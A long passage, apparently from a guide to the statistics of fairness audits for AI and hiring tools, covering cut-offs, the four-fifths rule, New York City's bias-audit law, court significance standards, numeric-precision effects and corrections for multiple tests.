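Suppose a résumé model's scores are normally distributed in two groups, with a mean of 0.5 in both and a standard deviation of 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The model is fair by the Z-test's definition because the expected scores are equal. It also looks fair to an employer who interviews everyone above 0.5, because half of each group scores above that cut-off.

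An employer who interviews only people scoring above 0.7 will interview 2.3% of group A and 9.1% of group B, because 0.7 is two standard deviations above the mean in group A but only 1.33 in group B. The next table repeats this calculation for other cut-offs. Its last column gives the absolute value of Z for 500 applicants per group, if the sample shares match the true ones.

| Cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Z |
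|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 97.7% | 90.9% | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 30.9% | 36.9% | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 0.63 | 3.7 |
| 0.70 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 0.25 | 4.7 |

The favored group also depends on the cut-off. An employer with a lenient cut-off of 0.3 selects more of group A, and one with a strict cut-off selects more of group B. A test of means would detect neither gap, however large the sample. At a cut-off of 0.7, the two-proportion test has 80% power with about 176 applicants per group.

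### The power lost by scoring yes or no

In that example the groups differ only in spread. When they differ in their means, which is the usual worry, turning scores into yes or no throws information away. Take two normal groups with the same standard deviation and a gap of $d$ standard deviations between their means. With $n$ scores per group, the test of means has an expected Z of $d\sqrt{n/2}$. If the cut-off lies $z$ standard deviations above the mean, a small gap changes the share above it by $\varphi(z)\,d$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve. A yes-or-no score with rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the cut-off multiplies Z by

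$$\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

To make up for the loss, the auditor has to divide the sample size by the square of this factor. The power figures below are for a gap of 0.2 standard deviations and 400 scores per group.

| Test | Power | Sample needed, relative to the test of means |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 81% | 1 |
| Share above the mean | 62% | 1.6 |
| Share above 1 standard deviation | 47% | 2.3 |
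| Share above 2 standard deviations | 17% | 7.6 |

The cut-offs of ±0.8 that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment discard much of the information in the scores. Only 2.6% of the generative model's replies to male prompts scored above 0.8 and 0.7% below −0.8, so about 97% counted as neither, and a reply scoring 0.79 was treated the same as one scoring −0.79. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid VADER's errors on short texts, and that works if its extreme scores are more reliable than its middling ones, which seems plausible. But random scoring errors only add variance to a test of means, and 300,000 pairs were enough to make up for that. The positive-sentiment gap had a p-value of 0.028 at a cut-off of 0.8. It could easily have been above 0.05 at 0.7 or 0.9, and nothing about chatbots makes 0.8 the natural choice. Reporting the mean VADER score next to the two rates would have shown whether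 the result depended on the cut-off.

### When the deployed system has a cut-off

A cut-off is the right choice when the system being audited acts on one. If a moderation filter hides every comment that scores above 0.9 for toxicity, users care whether their comments are hidden, and a shift in the mean score from 0.10 to 0.12 may not change that. The auditor should then compare the share of each group's comments that score above 0.9, and accept that this test has less power than a test of the means.

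This only works with the cut-off that the system uses. A default of 0.5 can be badly wrong for a language model, because the probabilities that such models attach to their answers are often far from the true frequencies. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) asked a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, whether people in US census data had a job. At a cut-off of 0.5, it classified 0.094% of them as employed, about 71 people out of 75,763, but the true share was 45%. With so few positives, the gap between men and women must be far below five percentage points, so the model would pass most fairness audits even though its predictions are useless.

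Many systems have a quota instead of a fixed cut-off. An employer with two vacancies takes the two best candidates, whatever their scores. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether the gap in average scores predicts who gets selected under a quota. They had ten open-weight models rate job applicants in pools of eight, one from each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and selected the top scorers in each pool. They did the same with English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. For each model, group and job or essay topic, they compared the gaps in average score and selection rate.

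| How well each measure predicted the gap in selection rates (correlation) | Résumés | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For résumés, the average gap was nearly useless as a predictor. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness, it often placed more biased models above less biased ones. They think the shape of the scores may explain this, because the essay scores were roughly symmetric while the résumé scores were very skewed to the left, with extreme outliers. A few very low scores can lower a group's mean without changing which candidates rank highest.

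The rank-biserial correlation is the share of cross-group pairs in which the group A candidate scores higher, minus the share in which the group B candidate does. The Mann–Whitney test examines this quantity, so although it is the wrong test for comparing expected scores, it is much more relevant when the system ranks people.

It isn't a general solution, though. In the example with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15, a random member of group A outscores a random member of group B half the time, so the rank-biserial correlation is zero. Yet if the groups are the same size and the employer takes the top 6% of applicants, group B gets about four-fifths of the places. The pools in the study were also small, and the models are now old. The safest approach is to apply the real quota to the audit's scores and test the resulting selection rates.

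### The four-fifths rule

Choosing a tolerance means deciding how much inequality to accept, which is a legal or ethical question rather than a statistical one. The best-known tolerance comes from US employment law. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and several other agencies adopted guidelines on how employers choose staff. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The ratio of the two rates is called the impact ratio, so the tolerance is an impact ratio of 0.8.

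Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or at similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. An employer can still defend a procedure that has adverse impact by validating it, for example with evidence that its scores predict performance on the job.

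In practice, auditors skip much of this. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes auditors who calculate one number on a test set and compare it with a fixed threshold such as four fifths. He argues that this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. At a cut-off of 0.3, group B's selection rate is 93% of group A's, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but group B's rejection rate is four times group A's. The same problem arises with Liu and colleagues' chatbots. The generative model gave negative replies to 0.714% of male prompts and 1.149% of female ones, a ratio of 0.62. Counting the replies that were not negative gives 99.3% and 98.9%, a ratio of 0.996. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule to a chatbot can therefore fail or pass the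 same replies, and the employment guidelines don't cover this choice, because "selected" has no obvious equivalent in a conversation.

The rule may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" on unintentional discrimination in hiring, almost certainly the ones that contain this rule. The withdrawal doesn't appear to have become final by early December 2026. It would remove the agencies' rule of thumb but not the statute. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes that the Trump administration is attacking this area of law, but that the Civil Rights Act's disparate-impact provisions, which cover practices that create unfair barriers whatever their intent, still protect workers from AI screening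 tools.

### The median score in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies the impact ratio to software that screens job candidates or employees up for promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Bias Audit* rule, if the tool selects or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two.

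If the tool gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) quotes the definition of the "scoring rate" as the rate at which people in a category score above that median. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates.

The city has in effect fixed the cut-off at the median, however the employer uses the scores. In the two-group example, the median is 0.5, both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.00. An employer using the same tool with a cut-off of 0.7 would select group B at four times the rate of group A, and the published audit would not show this difference.

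The median is a defensible cut-off because a vendor may sell one tool to hundreds of employers with different cut-offs, and a fixed rule stops anyone from choosing one that makes the results look better. Adding the scoring rate for the top 10% would still take very little work.

The rule sets no tolerance or significance level. It requires the auditor to calculate the ratios and report the number of people whose group is unknown, but a tool with a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one with a ratio of 1. The auditor may exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

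The law's reach has also been limited. Gerchick (2025) collected all 44 audit reports that were public in early November 2024, covering 116 audits, and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described the department as better funded and interested in algorithmic decisions, and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

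Passing a bias audit would be weak evidence that a hiring tool is fair. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study which found that such tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. In the city's own example, a vendor pools data from several employers, so gaps in opposite directions at different companies could cancel out.

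### When the ratio and the Z-test disagree

The city's rule illustrates its arithmetic with 2,571 invented applicants, and the example happens to contain a disagreement in each direction.

| Groups compared | Selected | Impact ratio | Pooled Z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white applicants | 170 of 390, 412 of 797 | 0.84 | 2.62 | 0.009 |
| Native American women and white men | 7 of 17, 215 of 412 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

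The gap between Black and white applicants is eight percentage points and clearly significant, yet it passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Native American women fails, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. They make up 0.7% of the data, so the auditor could have left them out of the ratios.

(The example has a slip that a hand check exposes. Its row for all Hispanic applicants has 204 selected out of 408, while the rows for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 out of 395, and only the smaller figures agree with the totals by sex. With the correction, the group's impact ratio drops from 0.97 to 0.84.)

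The two rules disagree because a ratio ignores the sample size and a Z-test depends heavily on it. For any pair of rates, there is a sample size at which a ratio of exactly 0.8 becomes significant at the 0.05 level:

| Higher rate | Lower rate at a ratio of 0.8 | Applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 35 |
| 50% | 40% | 188 |
| 5% | 4% | 3,300 |

Below that size, a tool can break the four-fifths rule without a significant gap, while above it a tool can satisfy the rule and still have a significant gap. The four-fifths rule also has a false alarm rate, which depends on the sample size and selection rate and isn't chosen in advance. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants and there are 50 per group, one group's selection rate falls below four fifths of the other's in about 26% of audits. With 500 per group, this happens in about one in 2,000 audits. But if the tool selects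 only 5% of applicants, the false alarm rate with 500 per group is about 41%, because only about 25 people are selected from each group.

A confidence interval for the ratio puts both kinds of information in one place. It is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p_A}{x_A}+\frac{1-\hat p_B}{x_B}}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the numbers of people selected. For Black and white applicants the standard error is 0.067, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.74 to 0.96. For Native American women and white men it runs from 0.44 to 1.40. So the first comparison shows a real gap that may or may not be larger than the rule allows, and the second shows almost nothing. To establish that a tool is within the tolerance, the auditor needs the whole interval above 0.8, which is the logic of equivalence testing.

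### Two or three standard deviations

US courts have their own version of the significance level, and it comes from two Supreme Court decisions of 1977. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Over eleven years the county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican American. A random draw would have produced about 688. The standard deviation of that number is

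$$\sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} = 12.0$$

so the shortfall of 349 is about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court gave a general rule for large samples, that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random.

This is a one-sample Z-test. It treats the county's population share as known, so the standard error has one term instead of two.

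*Hazelwood School District v. United States* applied the rule to hiring. The district, near St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, and 15 of them were Black. The parties disagreed about which teachers to compare the hires with. In the wider area including the city, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the expected number was 62, more than six standard deviations above 15. Without the city, the share was 5.7% and the expected number was 23, less than two standard deviations above 15. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which comparison group to use. Any cut-off between two and three standard deviations would have given the same two results, so the outcome of the test depended on the comparison group.

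"Two or three" also covers a wide range. On the normal curve, two standard deviations correspond to a two-sided p-value of 0.046 and three to 0.0027. The gap between Black and white applicants in the city's example (Z = 2.62) and the positive-sentiment gap of Liu and colleagues (Z = 2.19) both fall between these cut-offs. Moving from two to three makes false alarms much rarer, but the auditor then needs about 83% more scores to keep the power at 80%.

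That trade-off should depend on what happens after a rejection, so there is no reason to use 0.05 for every test. A developer who screens a model before release and follows up each alarm with more tests can reasonably use a level of 0.10, because a false alarm means only a day's extra work. A regulator about to fine a company has reason to require three standard deviations.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff with a statistically significant gap must also show, at the first stage of a case, that the gap is large enough to matter in practice. In statistical terms, this is a question about effect size, and lowering the significance level doesn't answer it.

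### A verdict that depended on rounding

Sharp thresholds are also a problem when a result lies very close to the threshold. Zhang and Chu measured how much fairness audits depend on details of the computer's arithmetic that no audit report mentions. They kept the model, the people, the cut-off and the audit code fixed, and changed only how the hardware did the arithmetic. They tested three conventional kinds of model, including logistic regression, and two language models with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, on predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission.

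One common setting speeds up a graphics processor by rounding the numbers that go into each matrix multiplication. It changed 41 of the small language model's 204,204 decisions on one processor and 39 on another. Only about 22 people were affected on both, so who got a different decision depended partly on the processor.

The faster setting changed no verdict in the planned audits, but it changed one when Zhang and Chu weighted the records to represent the population. In the reference run, the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income differed by 0.04999, within the study's tolerance of 0.05. With the faster setting, the difference was 0.0501 on one processor and 0.0503 on the other, both above the tolerance.

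With about 39,000 people in the sample, the standard error of that gap is at least half a percentage point. The rounding moved the gap by no more than about a sixteenth of a standard error, while a different sample could easily have moved it by a full standard error. The audit therefore never established whether the true gap is above or below 0.05. An auditor who reported "0.050, plus or minus 0.010" would not have had to retract anything. The printed verdict is fragile mainly because it reduces a number with a wide margin of error to pass or fail.

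Larger changes came from the compressed formats that companies use to run models cheaply. The 24-billion-parameter model failed an employment audit by sex at full precision, with a gap of 5.7 points between men and women, but passed in an 8-bit format, with a gap of 4.2. Most of this apparent gain in fairness came from an upward shift in scores relative to a fixed cut-off, which raised the share of people classified as employed from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version also failed, with a gap of 5.4 points, and the remaining difference between the versions was well within sampling error.

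For the small language model and two of the conventional models, the compressed formats changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained 0.05, and none of the other 43. No setting changed a four-fifths verdict. Whether the interval contains the cut-off is therefore a useful guide to which verdicts might change. But Zhang and Chu found this pattern after seeing the results, and it failed at least once at a different cut-off, where an 8-bit format passed a test that the reference run had failed with an interval of 0.065 to 0.081.

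They propose reporting a "stability interval" alongside the ordinary confidence interval. This is the range of each gap over a list of settings declared beforehand. They argue that the auditor should write the list, because a company that writes its own list can certify only its own choice.

### Multiverse analysis and fixing thresholds in advance

The choice of arithmetic is one of many that can change a test's conclusion even when the model stays the same. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of such choices and reports all the results. Zhang and Chu cite one in which design and evaluation choices gave a single model very different fairness scores, so someone could "hack" the metric by picking a convenient combination.

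We can judge the two résumé groups, with 500 applicants each, at the five cut-offs in the first table, using the four-fifths rule, a tolerance of five percentage points, a Z-test at the 0.05 level and a three-standard-deviation test. Of the 20 verdicts, 7 are passes and 13 are failures. All four verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5, the default in most software, are passes, so a vendor could report only those without lying.

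A multiverse analysis shows how the verdict changes with these choices, but it doesn't settle which verdict to act on. If the employer interviews people who score above 0.7, the results for other cut-offs describe a system that nobody uses and shouldn't count as evidence of fairness. The method suits choices that nothing outside the audit determines, such as whether "positive" sentiment starts at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If the gap between groups has the same direction and roughly the same size at every cut-off, the choice doesn't matter much.

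The other protection is to fix the thresholds before seeing any scores. The cut-off should come from the deployed system, the tolerance from a law, a policy or an estimate of harm, and the significance level from how serious each kind of error would be. An auditor who tries several thresholds and keeps the best one has run several tests and has to correct for that.

Zhang and Chu went further than most by committing their plan to version control before any run and labeling every result as planned or exploratory. They acknowledge that the commit dates are their own record and not an external registration, which a skeptical reader would trust more.

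A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor one, as was the cut-off of 0.5 that classified 71 people as employed. For the larger language model, Zhang and Chu instead scored about 2,000 training records and set the cut-off so that the share above it matched the employment rate in the training data. On the test records, 44.7% scored above this cut-off, close to the true employment rate of 45%. Thresholds set this way are sensible, and using data that the audit doesn't reuse protects them from tampering.

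## Testing many measures and many groups at once

Checking several measures, groups or models increases the number of tests, just as trying several thresholds does. Suppose we run twenty independent tests on a perfectly fair chatbot at the 0.05 level. It has a 95% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

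This probability is the family-wise error rate. For $m$ independent tests at level $\alpha$, it equals $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 92% for fifty tests and 99% for a hundred.

### Three corrections on the same twenty p-values

Liu and colleagues compared each of their twenty p-values with a threshold of 0.05. Seventeen are below 0.0001. The other three are 0.004 (negative replies from the retrieval model, male against female prompts), 0.028 (positive replies from the generative model) and 0.210 (career words from the same model). Without a correction for multiple tests, nineteen of the twenty are significant.

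Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Seventeen of the p-values are below this threshold, but 0.004 is not. The correction works because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the false alarm probabilities for the individual tests, which is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05.

Holm's method, from 1979, starts at the same level and relaxes it as it goes:

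1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its level, and reject only the null hypotheses before it.

The 18th smallest p-value, 0.004, is below its threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.0167. The 19th, 0.028, is above its threshold of 0.05/2 = 0.025, so Holm's method rejects the first eighteen null hypotheses.

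Holm's method still keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the method reaches the first of these, it has rejected at most $20-m_0$ others, so the level at that point is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ p-values for true nulls to fall below $0.05/m_0$, which by Bonferroni's argument happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's, so the main reason to use Bonferroni's is that it comes with simple confidence intervals (for twenty tests, 3.02 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96).

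The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, compares each p-value with 0.0025 times its rank, counting from the smallest. It finds the largest p-value below its threshold and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. The 20th p-value, 0.210, is above 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, but the 19th, 0.028, is below 19 × 0.0025 = 0.0475, so the procedure rejects 19 null hypotheses.

| P-value | Rank | Bonferroni level | Holm level | Benjamini–Hochberg level |
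|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 17 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0425 |
| 0.004 | 18 | 0.0025 | 0.0167 | 0.0450 |
| 0.028 | 19 | 0.0025 | 0.0250 | 0.0475 |
| 0.210 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Number rejected** | | 17 | 18 | 19 |

Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient because it controls a different error, the false discovery rate, or the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. If an auditor rejects at every p-value up to 0.028, twenty fair tests would produce at most 20 × 0.028 = 0.56 false alarms on average, about 3% of the nineteen rejections. Raising the cutoff to 0.210 would allow 4.2 false alarms in twenty rejections, or 21%. Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To How Many Simultaneous Hypothesis Tests Can Normal, Student's t or Bootstrap*, use the same ratio to estimate the false discovery rate at a fixed level, and in their simulations that simpler approach selected nearly the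 same results.

The procedure guarantees nothing about a particular result near the margin. The p-value of 0.028 counts as significant because seventeen other results are overwhelming. If the other nineteen measures had shown nothing, its threshold would have been 0.0025. An auditor could even rescue a weak finding by adding a few measures that are certain to be significant.

Auditors who can accept a single false alarm can use a compromise threshold. Fan and colleagues show that the probability of at least $k$ false alarms can't exceed the sum of the tests' false alarm rates divided by $k$. Testing each of twenty measures at 0.005 keeps the probability of two or more false alarms at or below 5%, and the 0.004 result is significant at that level.

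### Measures taken from the same replies

The 64% is correct for independent tests, but each group of five measures in the chatbot study comes from the same replies. A reply full of insults is likely to count as both offensive and negative, so false alarms on these measures tend to occur together. If all twenty tests were identical, the family-wise error rate would be 5%, but the average number of false alarms would still be one, because one fair chatbot in twenty would fail all twenty tests.

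Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections remain valid under any dependence, but positive dependence makes them stricter than necessary. An auditor can avoid this by shuffling the group labels many times, recalculating all twenty Z-statistics after each shuffle and recording the largest in absolute value. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the cutoff. It would be 1.96 for twenty identical tests and about 3.02 for independent ones.

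Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for a certain kind of positive dependence. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that it holds in large samples for yes-or-no scores in overlapping groups (such as women, women under 25 and all people under 25) when the auditor compares each group with a known target. They expect it to hold outside those conditions too. In their three simulated tasks, two of which broke the conditions, the false discovery rate stayed well below the intended 10%.

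A cautious auditor can use a version that works under any dependence between the tests, which divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 = 3.6. The p-value of 0.028 then fails and eighteen results remain, the same as with Holm's method. This makes the procedure much stricter to guard against a problem that may not exist. Holm's method also gives a stronger guarantee, so an auditor who is that worried may as well use it.

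### Which tests belong to one family

After the debiasing, Liu and colleagues ran twenty more tests on the retrained models. The interpretation of the two borderline results depends on whether these tests should be grouped with the original twenty.

| Tests counted as one family | Corrections that keep the 0.004 result | Corrections that keep the 0.028 result |
|---|---|---|
| Five measures for one model and one comparison | All three | Benjamini–Hochberg |
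| The twenty original tests | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| All forty tests | Benjamini–Hochberg | None |

With forty tests, the p-value of 0.028 is the 21st smallest and would have to be below 21 × 0.05/40 = 0.026. The chatbot's replies are the same in every row.

Two audits from 2026 handle multiple testing differently. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write explanations for people whom an algorithm had turned down, for example for credit or law school, and compared the explanations' accuracy, coverage and tone across groups. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 0.05 within batches, one for each combination of dataset, model, protected attribute and type of metric. They argue that yes-or-no and numeric metrics belong to different families of tests, and that unrelated attributes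 shouldn't share a batch either.

This is a reasonable way to divide the tests, but the guarantee applies only within a batch. The group comparisons cover eleven attributes, five models and two types of metric, which makes 110 batches. In a batch with no real differences, every rejection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate and up to 5% of such batches produce a finding. If no model treated any group differently, five or six of the 110 batches could still show a disparity. A batch without findings counts as zero in the false discovery rate, so the rate doesn't limit the share of false findings in the batches that the paper discusses.

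The strength of each result therefore still matters. GPT-4o mini mentioned students' health in 44% of explanations when the prompt carried a bad-health label and in 2% without it. The adjusted p-value is below 0.001, and the difference would remain significant under almost any choice of test family. Other adjusted p-values are 0.044, 0.045 and 0.048, and pooling those batches with ones that had no significant results would probably push them above 0.05.

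Abeliuk and colleagues compared the advice models gave to users with different Chilean names. They controlled the false discovery rate only within each comparison of word frequencies, and they acknowledge that they did not correct jointly across the nine domains of advice, three models and their other metrics. They therefore ask readers to treat patterns across domains as descriptive evidence. This includes the most prominent pattern, that status makes the most consistent difference in advice about employment.

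The label is honest, but we can go a little further. Ten metrics, nine domains, three models and two comparisons (gender and status) make about 540 tests, for which Bonferroni's level is 0.00009. GPT-4o mini's employment advice was more positive in tone for users with high-status names by 0.48 standard deviations. With about 177 replies per group, that is a Z of 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.000006, which survives. The gap in helpfulness, with a p-value of about 0.015, does not. (Both calculations ignore the fact that several replies share each surname, which makes the p-values too small.)

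A sensible family contains every test that could have produced the claim. If an auditor claims that a chatbot treats women worse on at least one measure, the family includes the tests on all the measures, even those that showed no significant difference and were left out of the summary. If three companies each want to know about their own model, there are three families. If the claim is that employment is the worst of nine domains, the family includes the tests for all nine, even if the auditor reports only one.

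No correction for multiple testing is needed when a model has to pass every test. Suppose a regulator certifies a chatbot only if it passes equivalence tests at the 5% level on all twenty measures. If the true gap exceeds the tolerance on any measure, the chatbot passes that test at most 5% of the time, so it is certified at most 5% of the time.

### The largest gap among many groups

Many audits reduce the results for many groups to one number, such as the gap between the best-treated group and the worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this number is too large on average, even for a model that treats every group the same. Each group's average includes sampling error, and the groups with the highest and lowest averages tend to be those whose errors widen the gap.

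Suppose a chatbot gives a helpful reply 80% of the time to everybody, and an auditor divides 5,000 replies evenly between the groups. The normal approximation gives these average gaps between the highest and lowest group:

| Groups | Replies per group | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 125 | 15 |
| 100 | 50 | 28 |

Combining race, sex and age can easily produce forty groups. The true gap is zero in every row, so an auditor who compared a chatbot's fairness across forty language groups with its fairness across ten age groups would wrongly conclude that language was the bigger problem.

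Impact ratios have the same bias, because the auditor divides each selection rate by the highest one. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants in ten groups of 50, the highest rate will typically be about 61% and the lowest about 39%. Their ratio is 0.64, well below four fifths.

The ordinary Z-test's critical value of 1.96 is right only for a pair of groups chosen in advance, not for the pair with the largest gap. If a model is fair, the gap between the highest and lowest group is significant at the 0.05 level in about 12% of audits with three equal-sized groups, 29% with five and 63% with ten. Zhang and Chu included this test in their study of computer arithmetic because auditors use it, and they point out that its p-values are too small. Compressed model formats changed five of its significance results. Two of these changes were in comparisons by sex, where there are only two groups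 and so no pair to choose, and they remained under other ways of calculating the standard error. The other three were in comparisons by race, and they disappeared in tests that corrected for the choice of pair and for repeated records from the same patient.

Lum and colleagues replace the largest gap with the variance of the true rates across groups, because the bias in estimating that variance has a simple formula. On average, the variance of the observed rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average squared standard error, so the auditor can subtract the second term. For a hundred groups of 50 that all have a true rate of 80%, that term is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points.

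Confidence intervals need a further correction. The bootstrap resamples replies that already contain sampling error and adds the same amount again, so the auditor has to subtract it twice. Lum and colleagues simulated a hundred groups and checked how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance:

| Equal group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
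| All groups have the same true rate | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| True rates range from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They also trained a model to predict high incomes from census data and compared how many true high earners it found in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, which would have indicated a clear disparity, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were very small, and the oldest made up only 0.1% of the test data.

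The double correction applies to the variance and doesn't correct the largest gap. An auditor who needs the largest gap can shuffle the group labels many times, record the largest gap after each shuffle, and compare the real one with these. This gives a valid test of whether the model treats all groups alike, but not a corrected estimate of how unequal the treatment is. Some auditors drop the small groups, which reduces the bias, but Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalize people who are already marginalized.

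### Bounds that hold for every group together

An auditor usually also wants to know which groups fare badly and by how much. Cherian and Candès offer a method that gives every group its own bound, with 95% confidence that all the bounds are correct at once. It works on records of past decisions and doesn't need access to the model:

1. Calculate the gap between each group's average and a target, such as the average over everybody.
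2. Resample the records with replacement many times and recalculate every gap. In each resample, find the largest error across all the groups, after scaling each group's error for its size.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these largest errors, undo the scaling for each group, and use the result as that group's margin of error.

The margin covers the largest error in 95% of resamples, so it covers all the errors at once in those resamples. Overlapping groups widen the margin less than they would with Bonferroni, because their errors rise and fall together. Without the scaling in step 2, the noise in the smallest groups would set the margin for every group.

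In one example, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 simulated records to check a method whose predictions should be right 90% of the time. They bounded its success rate on 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input that ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, no range of length 1 had a success rate below 80.2%. A Bonferroni correction for 1,275 tests would have required a critical value of about 4.

The guarantee is for large samples. In simulations with an intended confidence of 90%, all the bounds held simultaneously in 81% to 91% of trials, with samples of 100 to 1,600 records. For groups that make up less than about 1% of the data, the bounds are so loose that they may be useless, though the auditor can at least see from them that the data are inconclusive.

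Cherian and Candès use a weaker standard for flagging a group as harmed than for certifying it as well treated. They consider it worse to certify a group that is treated badly than to flag a problem that doesn't exist, so they control the family-wise error rate for certificates and the false discovery rate for flags. They tested the flags on records of 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They looked for groups whose members were wrongly labeled high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average, and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. Earlier work had found this problem among African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès narrowed it to the younger ones and also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25, an age pattern that tests by race alone would have missed.

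### Stricter levels need a better approximation

Bonferroni's correction for twenty tests raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02, where the normal approximation is less accurate. When scores are skewed, the error in each tail is proportional to $(2z^2+1)\varphi(z)$. Going from 1.96 to 3.02 cuts this error to about a sixth but cuts the tail probability to a twentieth, so the error is about three times larger relative to the tail probability.

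Under the $355\gamma^2$ rule, a single group with a skewness of 4 needs at least 5,680 scores. With that many, each tail probability is off by about 18% at the 0.05 level and by about 56% at the 0.0025 level. Reducing the error at 0.0025 to 18% would take about ten times as many scores.

Fan and colleagues work out how far this can go. For the t-statistic $T$ of one group of $n$ scores with skewness $\gamma$, the true tail probability divided by the normal one is roughly

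$$\frac{P(T>x)}{1-\Phi(x)} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma x^3}{3\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The other tail has the same exponent with the opposite sign. For the earlier toxicity audit, with a skewness of 4 and 8,100 outputs split 90 to 10, $\gamma/\sqrt{n}$ is replaced by the skewness of the difference, −0.119. At a threshold of 3.02 the exponent is about 1.1 in size, so one tail is about three times its nominal size and the other about a third. The two factors average 1.66, so the two-sided false positive rate is 1.66 times its nominal value. If all twenty measures were equally skewed, a nominal 5% family-wise error rate would be about 8%. Nearly all of the false alarms would make the minority group's replies look less toxic.

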